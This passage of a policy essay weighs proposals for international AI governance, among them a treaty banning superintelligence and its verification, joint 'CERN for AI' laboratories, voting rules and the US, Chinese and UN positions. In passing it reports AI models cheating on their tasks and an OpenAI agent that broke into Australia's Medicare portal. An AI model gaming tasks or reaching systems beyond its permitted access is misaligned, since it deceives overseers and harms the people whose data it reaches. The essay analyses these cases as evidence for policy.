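Miotti argues that developers train AI systems on huge amounts of data without understanding how the resulting systems work. Amodei has put our understanding at perhaps 3%. Scher and colleagues add that companies still can't reliably stop users from getting round a model's safeguards or stop models from cheating on their tasks. These problems, they say, should be much easier than controlling something cleverer than people. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026 fits that account and is good evidence that present methods are inadequate, but it can't show that researchers will fail to find better ones or that failure would end in extinction.

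Estimates of that danger differ widely. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. They cite a Wikipedia page, ControlAI's own list of quotations, and a survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In the survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most put the chance below 10%.

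A lower estimate of the risk doesn't settle the matter, because in a world of 8 billion people, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of everyone dying means 8 million expected deaths. But calculations like this can justify almost any restriction, and the benefit of a ban depends on how much it reduces the risk. Scher and colleagues accept that a ban would mean forgoing useful AI and harming industry and financial markets, but they don't estimate how large these losses would be. If better general-purpose models would speed up medical research, a ban lasting decades could lead to many preventable deaths, even with exceptions for specialised medical systems.

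If nobody can control superintelligence, it makes little difference who wins the race to build it. Miotti argues that it would pursue its own objectives, so its owner could not use it like a weapon. Scher and colleagues think that even a controllable version would be dangerous, because it might give between one and ten people unrivalled economic, military or technological power.

An opponent could reply that a careful developer with a lead might pause briefly and use its AI systems to work out how to control stronger ones. OpenAI once had a team for this, and Anthropic still works on it. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable enough and trustworthy enough. The developer might also have little time, since they estimate that the United States could pause alone for only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. In one of the historical studies that Hatz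 reviews, Toby Ord draws a similar conclusion from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He concludes that ideas would leak even under such strict secrecy, leaving little time for safety work.

The second premise is therefore fairly plausible if one accepts the first. Someone who thinks the control problem can be solved within months has good reason to reject both.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports that when JD Vance, the US vice president, was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Miotti's answer to this concern relies on the narrow supply chain for chips and the visibility of large data centres. He says Western and like-minded countries control the supply chain, but Scher and colleagues note that China has begun to make significant AI chips of its own.

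Satellites would probably expose the construction of a data centre as large as today's largest, but a covert project might manage with a much smaller one. A thousand hidden H100s could exceed the draft's main limit in 12 days, and at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner. The project would struggle to replace its chips as they wore out, since inspectors would be tracking new ones, but better methods could make the remaining chips more useful.

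A ban that lasted decades would therefore rely more and more on its restrictions on research, which are the hardest part to verify. Miotti warns that within a few years the resources needed might become too small to monitor. He says this is a reason to act quickly, but it is also a reason to doubt that a ban could last.

The draft would let people keep using existing models, which has become less safe since it was published. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that such models could not obviously do much to help build superintelligence. By 2026, Scher expected that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, before any agreement took effect. In that case, inspectors would have to examine what people asked the models to do, which is much more intrusive than counting the operations in a training run.

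### Abuse of the monitoring system

Governments could misuse such powers even if the ban worked. The draft would concentrate AI hardware in known places, track researchers' jobs and give officials a say over what scientists may publish. Scher also considers lie detectors, undercover operations and software that monitors employees' computers. A government that already persecutes its critics could use the search for secret AI projects as an excuse to watch them.

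Scher and colleagues concede the danger but think that an unregulated race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. That comparison depends on the assumption that somebody will soon build superintelligence if governments do nothing. If superintelligence is decades away or never arrives, people would live under the surveillance for little benefit.

Baker and colleagues suggest limits that would reduce the potential for abuse. Their scheme covers only computation on thousands of advanced chips over several months, which leaves out ordinary users and most university research. They would use technology that checks a company's claims without revealing its models or data, and would require several parties to approve any use of monitoring equipment to shut chips down. These limits suit large training runs better than secret research by a few people, so a treaty to prevent both would have to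 give up some protection against abuse.

States can test verification equipment before they agree on a ban. Baker and colleagues point out that much of this work is the same for milder rules, such as a requirement that models pass safety tests before wide release. If network devices and power sensors proved reliable in a few volunteers' data centres, negotiators would have a much better idea of which limits they could enforce.

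## Joint laboratories and shared access to AI

A treaty that caps AI development requires states to give something up, while a joint laboratory could offer them safer models, cheaper access or a share of the profits. People often call any such laboratory a "CERN for AI", but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the phrase and finds no consistent view of their form or purpose. The proposals below aim to do safety research, spread access to AI, or build the most advanced systems.

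The confusion matters because the plans conflict, and a government that agreed to a "CERN for AI" could join an institution quite unlike CERN. TIME published an article on whether a "CERN for AI" would look like a plan for the world's only advanced AI laboratory. Unlike CERN, which publishes its physics, that laboratory would be one of the most secure places on Earth.

### Safety research alone

The AI Safety Project, a shared laboratory for safety research proposed by Ho and colleagues, comes closest to the original CERN. Safety methods benefit everyone, including firms that paid nothing towards them, so each firm has reason to spend too little on them, a problem that a common budget would help with. Ho and colleagues expect governments that take the risks seriously, such as those of the United States and Britain, to start the Project with AI companies and civil society groups, but they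 don't propose a budget or say how to divide the costs. The Project would publish what it learned about safety. Members could jointly own its other inventions or get cheap licences to them, which would give more states a reason to join.

Companies would provide the models under negotiated agreements, and they might well refuse. A visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, find out how the company trained it, or use its answers to train an imitation. Ho and colleagues suggest giving researchers only the access their work requires. Someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities can often use an API, an interface that lets people send requests to a model without having a copy of it. Someone who studies a model's internal computations needs the weights, but an older, less sensitive model might be enough.

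Older models may be good enough for basic research, but researchers can't use them to study problems that first appear in the newest systems. The agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The developers that signed the Paris Call promised independent experts access, and a Safety Project could start by asking them which models that promise covers.

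The Project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can study new systems closely and object to bad decisions. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, which would keep the researchers inside the companies. But the companies would still pay them, so the Project would need rules on conflicts of interest.

Safety research can also speed up the race to build more capable AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, give the example of a method that gets the same performance from a smaller, less opaque system. If researchers published it, companies could apply it to their largest systems and make them much more capable. The Project would therefore have to hold back some of its results, even though open publication is one of the main attractions of the CERN model.

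### Access for people the market serves badly

Ho and colleagues give three reasons why the market may fail the societies their Frontier AI Collaborative would serve. Companies may build systems that handle these societies' languages badly, charge more than people there can pay, or refuse the deep access that local developers need to adapt a model. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes. It could buy access from companies, pay them to develop what is missing, or build systems itself. It could own the systems it built, but presumably not the models to which it only bought access.

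One precedent is Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccination in poor countries. Gavi negotiates bulk contracts and sometimes promises to buy a vaccine before it exists, which gives manufacturers a reason to develop it. The same could work for AI. Suppose an AI farming adviser that speaks ten West African languages would cost $30 million to build and run, but local customers would pay only $12 million, so no company would build it for profit. If the Collaborative promised to buy another $20 million of access, the company would make $2 million.

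A subsidised model is of little use to a village without electricity or internet access. Ho and colleagues think the Collaborative would also have to pay for education and infrastructure and support local businesses. They doubt it would promote development effectively, since the same money might do more good in other programmes.

They also suggest a more speculative use for the Collaborative. A neutral coalition with its own powerful AI could make falling behind less dangerous for states, which would reduce the pressure to race. It could offer its technology to states that accept stricter rules, and use it to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure. But a system that is good at finding such flaws could also help attackers exploit them. If the Collaborative trained a frontier model, it might also become another competitor in the race.

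### One developer for the world

Hausenloy and colleagues would end the race by allowing only one organisation, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), to train advanced AI. They suggest limiting everyone else's training runs to 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Member states would make cloud-computing companies block larger runs, and would refuse advanced chips to countries that stayed outside the consortium or broke the rules. Andrea Miotti, one of the three authors, now campaigns for the ban described above.

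MAGIC would begin by experimenting on the largest existing models and trying to build systems of similar ability that it could prove safe. It would move on to more capable systems only after succeeding. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for new research. This rule is much stricter than any that a company facing competition is likely to follow, but a monopoly could follow it more easily because nobody else could overtake it.

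Member states would support the laboratory collectively and share its benefits, but Hausenloy and colleagues give no budget or formula for doing so. They expect the first benefits to be scientific, such as new medicines designed with specialised AI, because sharing a discovery with another country costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later, if they were safe enough. By then the profits could be enormous, and the members would have to agree how to divide them.

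The plan also doesn't specify how MAGIC would obtain companies' models. That was a smaller problem in 2023, when GPT-4 was about as capable as any model. A consortium founded now would start well behind the companies it was meant to replace, unless they handed over their models and many of their staff. Those staff would face background checks, monitoring of their private lives, possible imprisonment for leaks, and a ban on similar work after they left.

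Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large organisation can keep secrets, since the US military concealed the project's purpose while some 130,000 people worked on it. But it is a poor example, because Soviet spies infiltrated the project (see the previous section). A stolen MAGIC model would be especially dangerous if the moratorium had worked, because nobody else would have an equally capable model to defend themselves with.

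A single laboratory could also work slowly or make mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that several independent teams would probably make faster progress on safety, and consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure. The distribution of power is a greater difficulty for the proposal. *Taking control* (2023) presents MAGIC as a way for the world to have democratic oversight of highly dangerous AI, but most member states would not have their own people inside the most sensitive research and would have to trust those that did. They would also rely on the laboratory for technology they had promised not to develop themselves.

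### An American-led alliance

Belfield thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has military uses and either side could steal it. He proposes that the US government, its democratic allies and Western companies form a partnership to train frontier models, up to and including AGI. Members would include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU states.

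Cost is one reason to join a joint laboratory. Belfield estimated in 2024 that, if past trends continued, a single frontier training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the chip cluster needed to run it would cost about ten times as much. His main model for such a project is the programme behind the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and private contractors. Partners joined at one of three levels, depending on how much they paid, and their level affected how much technology they received and how soon they got the aircraft. The programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

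Companies would be partners in the alliance and could profit from its models. Governments would still let them train their own, but the newest chips would go to the alliance first, perhaps exclusively, until private frontier projects had little choice but to join. The United States would probably make the final decisions and get the greatest access. Allies could object or withdraw their money, energy and chip-making equipment, so they would have some influence even without a vote.

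Belfield compares the alliance with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. He compares only Western projects that would build advanced AI, so the rankings can't show that the alliance is better than a ban.

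Belfield argues that a clear lead would let the alliance take its time over safety, and that so many partners would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret. That might reassure China about an attack, but it would do much less to ease China's fear of permanent inferiority, since the alliance would keep the best chips from it. Belfield expects a state that could not win the race to accept American dominance, seek an agreement, or threaten coercion, which might include cyberattacks or even military strikes. In the experiment described earlier, players who fell behind took more risks. An alliance could therefore slow the race among Western companies while making the race with China more dangerous.

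### Sharing AI without spreading the danger

The more freely people can use and adapt a model, the less its supplier can do if they misuse it. These are the main ways to share a laboratory's work with a poorer country:

| What the country receives | What people there can do | What the supplier can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Finished results, such as the design of a drug | Use those results | Check them before release |
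| A model through an API | Get help with many tasks and build services on it | Monitor requests and block users |
| A copy held by a licensed organisation | Adapt the model and run it locally | Inspect the organisation and withdraw its licence |
| Published weights | Almost anything | Very little |

*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) describes how Microsoft and OpenAI caught hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using the companies' AI systems to improve cyberattacks. The companies could block the hackers because the models ran on the companies' own computers. The hackers could then have downloaded another developer's model and continued undetected.

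Vaccines are an attractive precedent because sharing them carries little danger. A vaccine protects the person who receives it, often protects people nearby, and would make a poor weapon. Gavi's methods could therefore help pay for AI, but they offer little guidance on controlling it. Hausenloy and colleagues also cite TRIPS, a trade agreement on intellectual property, for giving developing countries access to medicines. This is a strange choice, since TRIPS mainly obliges countries to protect patents and allows cheap copies of patented medicines only under certain conditions.

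Nuclear energy is a closer match because the same technology can produce electricity or weapons. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for power stations but not for bombs, for states that can't buy fuel elsewhere. States that receive it must accept inspections. Belfield would treat AI models similarly. His proposed alliance would train them centrally, then either offer an API or send copies to licensed organisations in member countries. Inspectors from his proposed AI agency would check that nobody passed on a copy or retrained one to give it dangerous abilities.

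Models are easy to copy, which weakens the nuclear comparison here as it does for an IAEA for AI. Someone with reactor fuel still needs an enrichment plant to make bomb material, whereas someone with a copy of a model may need only a modest number of chips to retrain it. The nuclear precedent therefore supports conditions on access, but they would be much harder to enforce once a copy had left the laboratory.

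An API solves much of that problem, but a hospital that depends on a foreign model can lose access to it overnight. The American export controls on Anthropic's most capable model were a warning of this. Poorer countries have good reason to want copies they control.

Ho and colleagues would exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that accept common safety rules. Requiring common safety rules could shut out peaceful countries that can't afford a regulator, unless the Governance Organization or the Collaborative helped them set one up.

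Belfield suggests in a footnote that poorer countries might bargain for access to AI. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, they can ask for a share of the benefits when others use their genetic resources, and they might be able to do the same with data for training AI. Rich countries would also gain if poorer ones prevented misuse that could spread abroad. But developers have already gathered huge amounts of data without such a deal, and Belfield says more work is needed to establish what bargaining power these countries have.

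For many uses, the conflict between access and safety is limited because anyone can already download fairly capable models. Mistral, a French company, planned to publish a new one in October 2026 that it said could challenge its rivals, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. Helping a clinic in Malawi run such a model adds little danger, because a criminal could download it anyway. The clinic lacks chips, trained staff and a version that works in Chichewa. The conflict is serious for the newest and most capable models. For those, an API is the safer choice if the supplier guarantees not to cut off countries that follow the rules.

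### Money promised and money found

Europe has gone furthest in using the CERN comparison. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said "We want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva" when she announced a plan for large shared data centres, or gigafactories. The Commission later explained that the comparison was symbolic and the plan aimed at EU countries, so Switzerland, which hosts CERN, could be excluded, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. The gigafactories were part of InvestAI, for which the Commission hoped to raise €200 billion in public and private money, as Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan* reported.

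Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched on 2 December 2026 with the Commission's support. A public consortium will own a non-profit laboratory, which will choose its own projects. The founders want both open science and new companies, but they have not yet decided who may reuse the results and models. The laboratory is due to start work in 2027 on systems that go beyond today's language models, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*.

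| Plan | Money sought or announced | Money committed, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public and at least €20 billion private | About €1 billion that the Commission can commit from its present budget |
| European Future AI Initiative | Over €1 billion in resources | €800 million over five years from private partners, partly as computing time and engineering help |
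| UN Global Fund for AI | No sum reported | No pledges reported |

The gigafactory figures come from Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro*, which adds that the rest of the Commission's share depends on an EU budget that member states are still negotiating. The first sites could open in mid-2028. Governments would receive computing time in proportion to what they paid, and could pass it on to research centres.

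The seven countries are also considering giving the new laboratory 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to running about 11,400 processors day and night. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% utilisation, as in the previous section's example, the yearly total would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. This is seven times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, but Belfield thought a single frontier run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹, or about 1,400 times as much. The allowance would be enough for useful research, but not for building the most advanced systems by current methods.

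The laboratory's founders want Europe to compete in AI, and do not intend the laboratory as a neutral project for the whole world. President Macron said at the close of the same Paris conference that "we can win this race and we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The laboratory is probably too small to speed the race up much.

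A smaller European scheme resembles the Collaborative more closely. In June 2026 the Commission awarded a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* (2026). In return, the consortium must build an openly available model that covers all 24 official EU languages, some of which private developers have neglected. A global fund could make the same arrangement for African or Asian languages.

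The UN is focusing on the countries that Europe's plans leave out. Its AI capacity-building network now has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). In July 2026 Guterres said he would urge the General Assembly to create a Global Fund for AI to pay for "skills, data and affordable computing power everywhere", Daily Sabah reported. The fund was still a proposal in late November. The centres might help with skills, but without the fund there is no obvious source of money for the regional pools of processors that participants at the Bridgetown summit requested.

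Harris and Deb propose that foundations fund an interim international institution for AI governance while governments negotiate a permanent one. They estimate that private American foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That much could pay for a trial pool of processors in one region, though not for a frontier laboratory. The trial would show governments what a larger pool might cost.

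## Membership, votes and whether the leading states would join

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. If both stayed out of an international body, its members could directly regulate only the remaining 10%. They could use trade to put pressure on the two countries, but inspectors could not enter American or Chinese data centres. Both governments will look closely at the rules on membership, voting and money before deciding whether to join, so those rules help determine whether the body could work.

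### Everyone or a few

A universal body would admit any state that accepted its treaty. Guterres made the usual case for this in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). States without AI companies can still suffer when a foreign model fails, and they have less reason to follow rules they had no part in writing. Roberts, Hine and colleagues note in *Global AI governance* (2024) that some states have refused to ratify Council of Europe conventions for that reason.

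But the members of a universal body find it hard to agree. In July 2026 an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI's rules. She replied that agreement among the UN's 193 members is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

A club would need fewer signatures. Roberts and colleagues think that a deal between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, leaving aside whether other countries would see it as legitimate. But in 2024 the three disagreed about regulation. The EU favoured new rules, the United States wanted few, and China combined self-discipline by industry with laws on particular problems.

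States can avoid such disagreements by forming a club without their rivals, and two groups did so in the summer of 2026. On 25 June, at the Pax Silica Summit in Washington, the American official Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes it as an appeal for partnerships among free-market economies in place of global governance. Three weeks later, 29 countries led by China signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Either club might set useful rules for its members, but neither can restrain a race between the United States and China.

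### Inside or outside the UN

Neither the UN nor a separate treaty can force rules on the United States or China. The General Assembly can create a UN body even if the United States objects, as it did with the scientific panel, but it can't order a state to admit inspectors. The Security Council can impose binding duties on every UN member, but China and the United States are permanent members, so either can veto them. A separate treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

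The choice still affects what the body can discuss. The UN's panel may not cover military AI, and the Bridgetown summit in November left it out as well, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Excluding military AI makes it easier for states to take part, but a safety body with the same limit might have to ignore a dangerous model once an army started using it.

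Some organisations fall between the two, such as the IAEA, which has its own treaty and members but reports to the UN. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent body outside the UN system, although its founding agreement commits it to upholding the purposes of the UN Charter.

### Outvoting the states that own the computers

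Suppose a body has 100 members. State A holds 45% of the world's frontier computing power, State B holds 42%, and the other 98 members share the remaining 13%. Each member has one vote, and a new safety standard needs a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes. The 98 smaller members can pass a standard that A and B both oppose. If A and B then leave, the standard covers 13% of the computing power.

The founders could add a second condition, that the members voting for a standard must together hold at least 60% of the computing power. Any member with more than 40% could then block a standard alone. A and B could each do this, because the other members hold only 55% without A and 58% without B. The smaller members would also keep some power, because A and B hold 87% of the computing power between them but have only two votes, so they would need 65 other members to pass anything.

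The table also applies these rules to the real American and Chinese shares of about 75% and 15%.

| Rule for passing a standard | Who can block alone if A has 45% and B has 42%? | Who can block alone if A has 75% and B has 15%? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of members | Nobody | Nobody |
| Two-thirds of members, who also hold 60% of computing power | A or B | Only A |
| Consensus | Any member | Any member |

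With the real shares of computing power, the 60% rule would give a veto to the United States but not to China, because the other members together hold 85%. The Chinese government would have little reason to join on those terms. To give China a veto too, the founders would have to raise the threshold above 85%.

The rule would also reward states for building data centres, which is a bad incentive in a body meant to calm a race. China could get a veto under the 60% rule by raising its share above 40%, and the United States would have a new reason to stop it. Members would also argue about how to count an American company's chips in places such as the Gulf. Naming the states whose consent is necessary, as the UN Charter does for the Security Council, would be simpler, but such privileges are very hard to take away later.

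No member of the IAEA's Board of Governors has a veto. Under the agency's Statute, each of the Board's 35 members has one vote. A simple majority of those present and voting decides most questions, while the budget needs two-thirds. The states most advanced in nuclear technology get regular seats instead of extra votes. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members of the next Board, largely on that basis, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. In June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3 to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, with China and Russia voting against.

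The big nuclear powers can accept this voting rule partly because the agency mostly inspects other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises accept them voluntarily. If the Board reports a violation to the Security Council, any of those five can veto sanctions. An AI agency would mainly have to inspect the United States and China, so they would give up much more by accepting the same rule.

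Negotiators could give the two powers a veto over new rules but not over inspections under rules they had already accepted. The draft treaty against superintelligence gives them a veto over both. The narrower veto would still protect each power from unexpected obligations. Neither could block inspections at home, but each would gain something because its rival couldn't block them either.

### Who pays, and who else gets a seat

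A state can also exert pressure by withholding money. The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget under the current scale, and China owes about 20%. A body that used the same scale would depend on them for about 42% of its income, and a late payment from either could delay inspections. Voluntary contributions are no safer, because donors can stop giving. The founders could charge companies a fee for each large training run, but the body would then lose income whenever it persuaded them to train less.

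Companies know the most about frontier models, so any international body will need their help, but that doesn't settle whether they should have votes. An opinion article from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) claimed that WAICO would give companies voting rights and have several tiers of membership. The article appeared a year before the founding agreement, and reports of the signing mention neither feature.

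Roberts and colleagues think companies would be more likely to capture an "IAEA for AI" than the original agency, because AI companies could profit so much from shaping the rules. They cite the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded with academics and campaign groups in 2016. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in 2020 because it concluded that the Partnership wasn't changing how its member companies behaved. Altman himself told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

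The UN launched the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026 with more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Signatories of an open letter complained that it has no members from civil society or universities. The American and Chinese governments are also absent.

One signatory, Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's safety at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with marginalised people are the first to hear from those affected by AI. This objection is practical as well as democratic, because an advice charity may meet several people in a week who lost a benefit because of a faulty model, while an executive may never meet one.

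The Commission can't make rules, which limits the harm its membership can do. Its job is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. Its founders modelled it on the Broadband Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 2010. After 15 years of that body's advocacy, a quarter of the world's people were still offline. But a group with this membership can influence which problems governments hear about first, and it would be a poor model for a body with more power.

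Each member state of the International Labour Organization has long sent four voting delegates to its annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. An AI body could similarly reserve a delegate for people affected by AI, although it would be harder to decide who speaks for them than for workers with trade unions. The body would also have to pay for expert help for these delegates. Roberts and colleagues cite research on financial regulation which found that campaign groups object less often as proposals become more technical, so a seat alone might achieve little.

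### What the United States has ruled out

The Trump administration has consistently opposed global governance of AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported. Trump told the General Assembly much the same on 22 September, and the next day Kratsios told the Security Council that a "prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

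Other members wanted more. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported the American, Chinese, French and British positions. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published the British speech as *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). 尚 and 谭 (2026), reporters for China's state news agency, described Russia's position in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

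| Government | What its representative asked for |
|---|---|
| United States | National regulation, with international bodies sharing good practice |
| China | Better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation |
| Russia | Controls that each state decides for itself, and talks between governments by consensus |
| France | Common rules and a global governance mechanism under the UN |
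| Britain | A single set of global principles and standards |

American officials object to a regulator more than to cooperation. Kratsios told the Council that it should help countries build their own expertise, and two days later the United States agreed to the incident channel with China. A two-party channel avoids the problems of voting and membership because both governments must agree before anything happens. But other countries learn only what those governments choose to share. If an American agent broke into another Australian database, Australia might still have to wait for the company to tell it.

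Amodei asked the Security Council for agreements narrow enough for every country to support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also asked for ways to verify what frontier systems can do. The United States could probably accept the ban more easily than verification, which might bring foreign inspectors into American laboratories.

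Jurisdictional certification ought to suit the American government better than a world regulator. Each country would write and enforce its own law, as Kratsios has urged other countries to do. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said. But foreign auditors would assess American law, and Kratsios would very likely object to that as he does to global governance.

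Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins in superintelligence wins, and that the United States leads China "by a lot", MeriTalk reported. He also dismissed warnings that AI could kill everyone. In terms of the two games described earlier, he puts a high value on racing alone and a low value on shared restraint. A different voting rule wouldn't change his mind, because he objects to the body's purpose. More evidence of danger might, and so might an election. His term ends in January 2029, and treaty negotiations could easily last longer.

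### What China has offered

China asks for more international governance than the United States does, but it is less clear what China would accept. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to work more closely together and to give development and security equal weight. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls on chips were damaging the prospects for cooperation. A body that enforced its rules by withholding chips, as Belfield proposes, would face the same objection.

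WAICO is China's most concrete step. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, aiming to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Eight more countries soon joined, bringing the total to 37, about a fifth of the UN's membership. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, as SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports.

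When China proposed WAICO in 2025, the foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. SESEC, which represents European standards organisations in China, found in August 2026 that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. If WAICO gives China a dominant vote, other members will have much the same reason to distrust it as China has to distrust an American-led body.

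President Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to the Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. It appeals to countries that Europe's laboratories and America's partnerships leave out, but that appeal doesn't show that China would let foreigners inspect its own frontier models. Supporting global rules has required little of China so far, because the American refusal means that nobody is close to asking China for such inspections.

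### From the advisory body to Bridgetown

The UN has been trying to build something that both powers might tolerate. In 2023 Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI, which considered an international agency but did not recommend one. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed lighter measures, including a scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments and a global fund. It added that states might need a stronger institution, with powers to verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The incidents of 2026 make it easier to argue that this condition has been met, though the report doesn't define how serious the risks would have to be.

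Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, credit the report with helping to create the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The organisation behind their article had sent the advisory body a plan for an international panel, so they have some stake in the panel's success.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres announced the fund there, along with a pledge on child safety, a network to help countries build their skills, and an initiative on AI's environmental costs. He later said, according to Berliner Zeitung, that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before. This is progress on participation, but the Dialogue is only a forum for discussion. Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the ITU, said the same week that binding global frameworks were essentially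 out of reach in the present political climate.

Guterres went further at the Bridgetown summit in November. He wants an AI Risk Management Framework within a year. It would combine safety tests, standards and transparency, with independent checks on advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents. According to dpa-AFX, the formal call is only for states to "begin discussions" on it. A year seems very ambitious for a framework that states haven't yet agreed to negotiate.

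The UN chief tried to make the framework easy to join. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he didn't want one model for every country. He asked for common terms and comparable assessments, so that a test result from one country could be understood in another. That leaves regulation with national governments, as Kratsios wants, but the demand for independent oversight may deter the United States from joining.

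The summit's closing declaration is a political appeal with no firm promises of money. The Global Fund for AI has a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the declaration names no donors. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from the US or Chinese governments. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade both governments.

### Strengthening the bodies that exist

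Roberts and colleagues would put more effort into helping existing institutions work together better and giving them more capacity, and less into founding a central body. These institutions, which include the UN, the OECD, the G7, UNESCO and several standards organisations, already form a weak regime complex for AI. New institutions could fill gaps, but only as a second priority.

The case for using existing bodies instead of founding a new agency is partly political. States compete over AI, distrust each other and disagree about which risks come first, which makes an agency harder to found. The IAEA was easier to found because governments were creating many international bodies at the time and, unlike with AI, agreed about the danger. If talks in one existing body stall, states can still make progress in another.

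They also argue that AI is too varied for one agency. Rules for autonomous weapons have little in common with technical standards for managing business risks. A single regulator would need extraordinary powers to cover everything, and a fixed mandate might soon be out of date. Their main precedent is climate policy. After the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, governments relied less on one central agreement and encouraged cities, companies and states to act separately, while the IPCC supplied shared evidence.

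This argument is persuasive for AI as a whole but weaker for frontier training, which involves only a few companies and facilities. The concentrated supply chain for advanced chips suggests that AI does have physical bottlenecks like those of nuclear materials, though Roberts and colleagues say it doesn't. A small agency that monitored only large training runs wouldn't need power over hospitals, banks and weapons.

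The climate comparison also fails for the worst risks. Warming slows if nine out of ten large polluters cut their emissions, but a single careless AI developer out of ten might still build a system that nobody can control. Reducing the number of careless developers still helps, because it lowers the chance of such a disaster.

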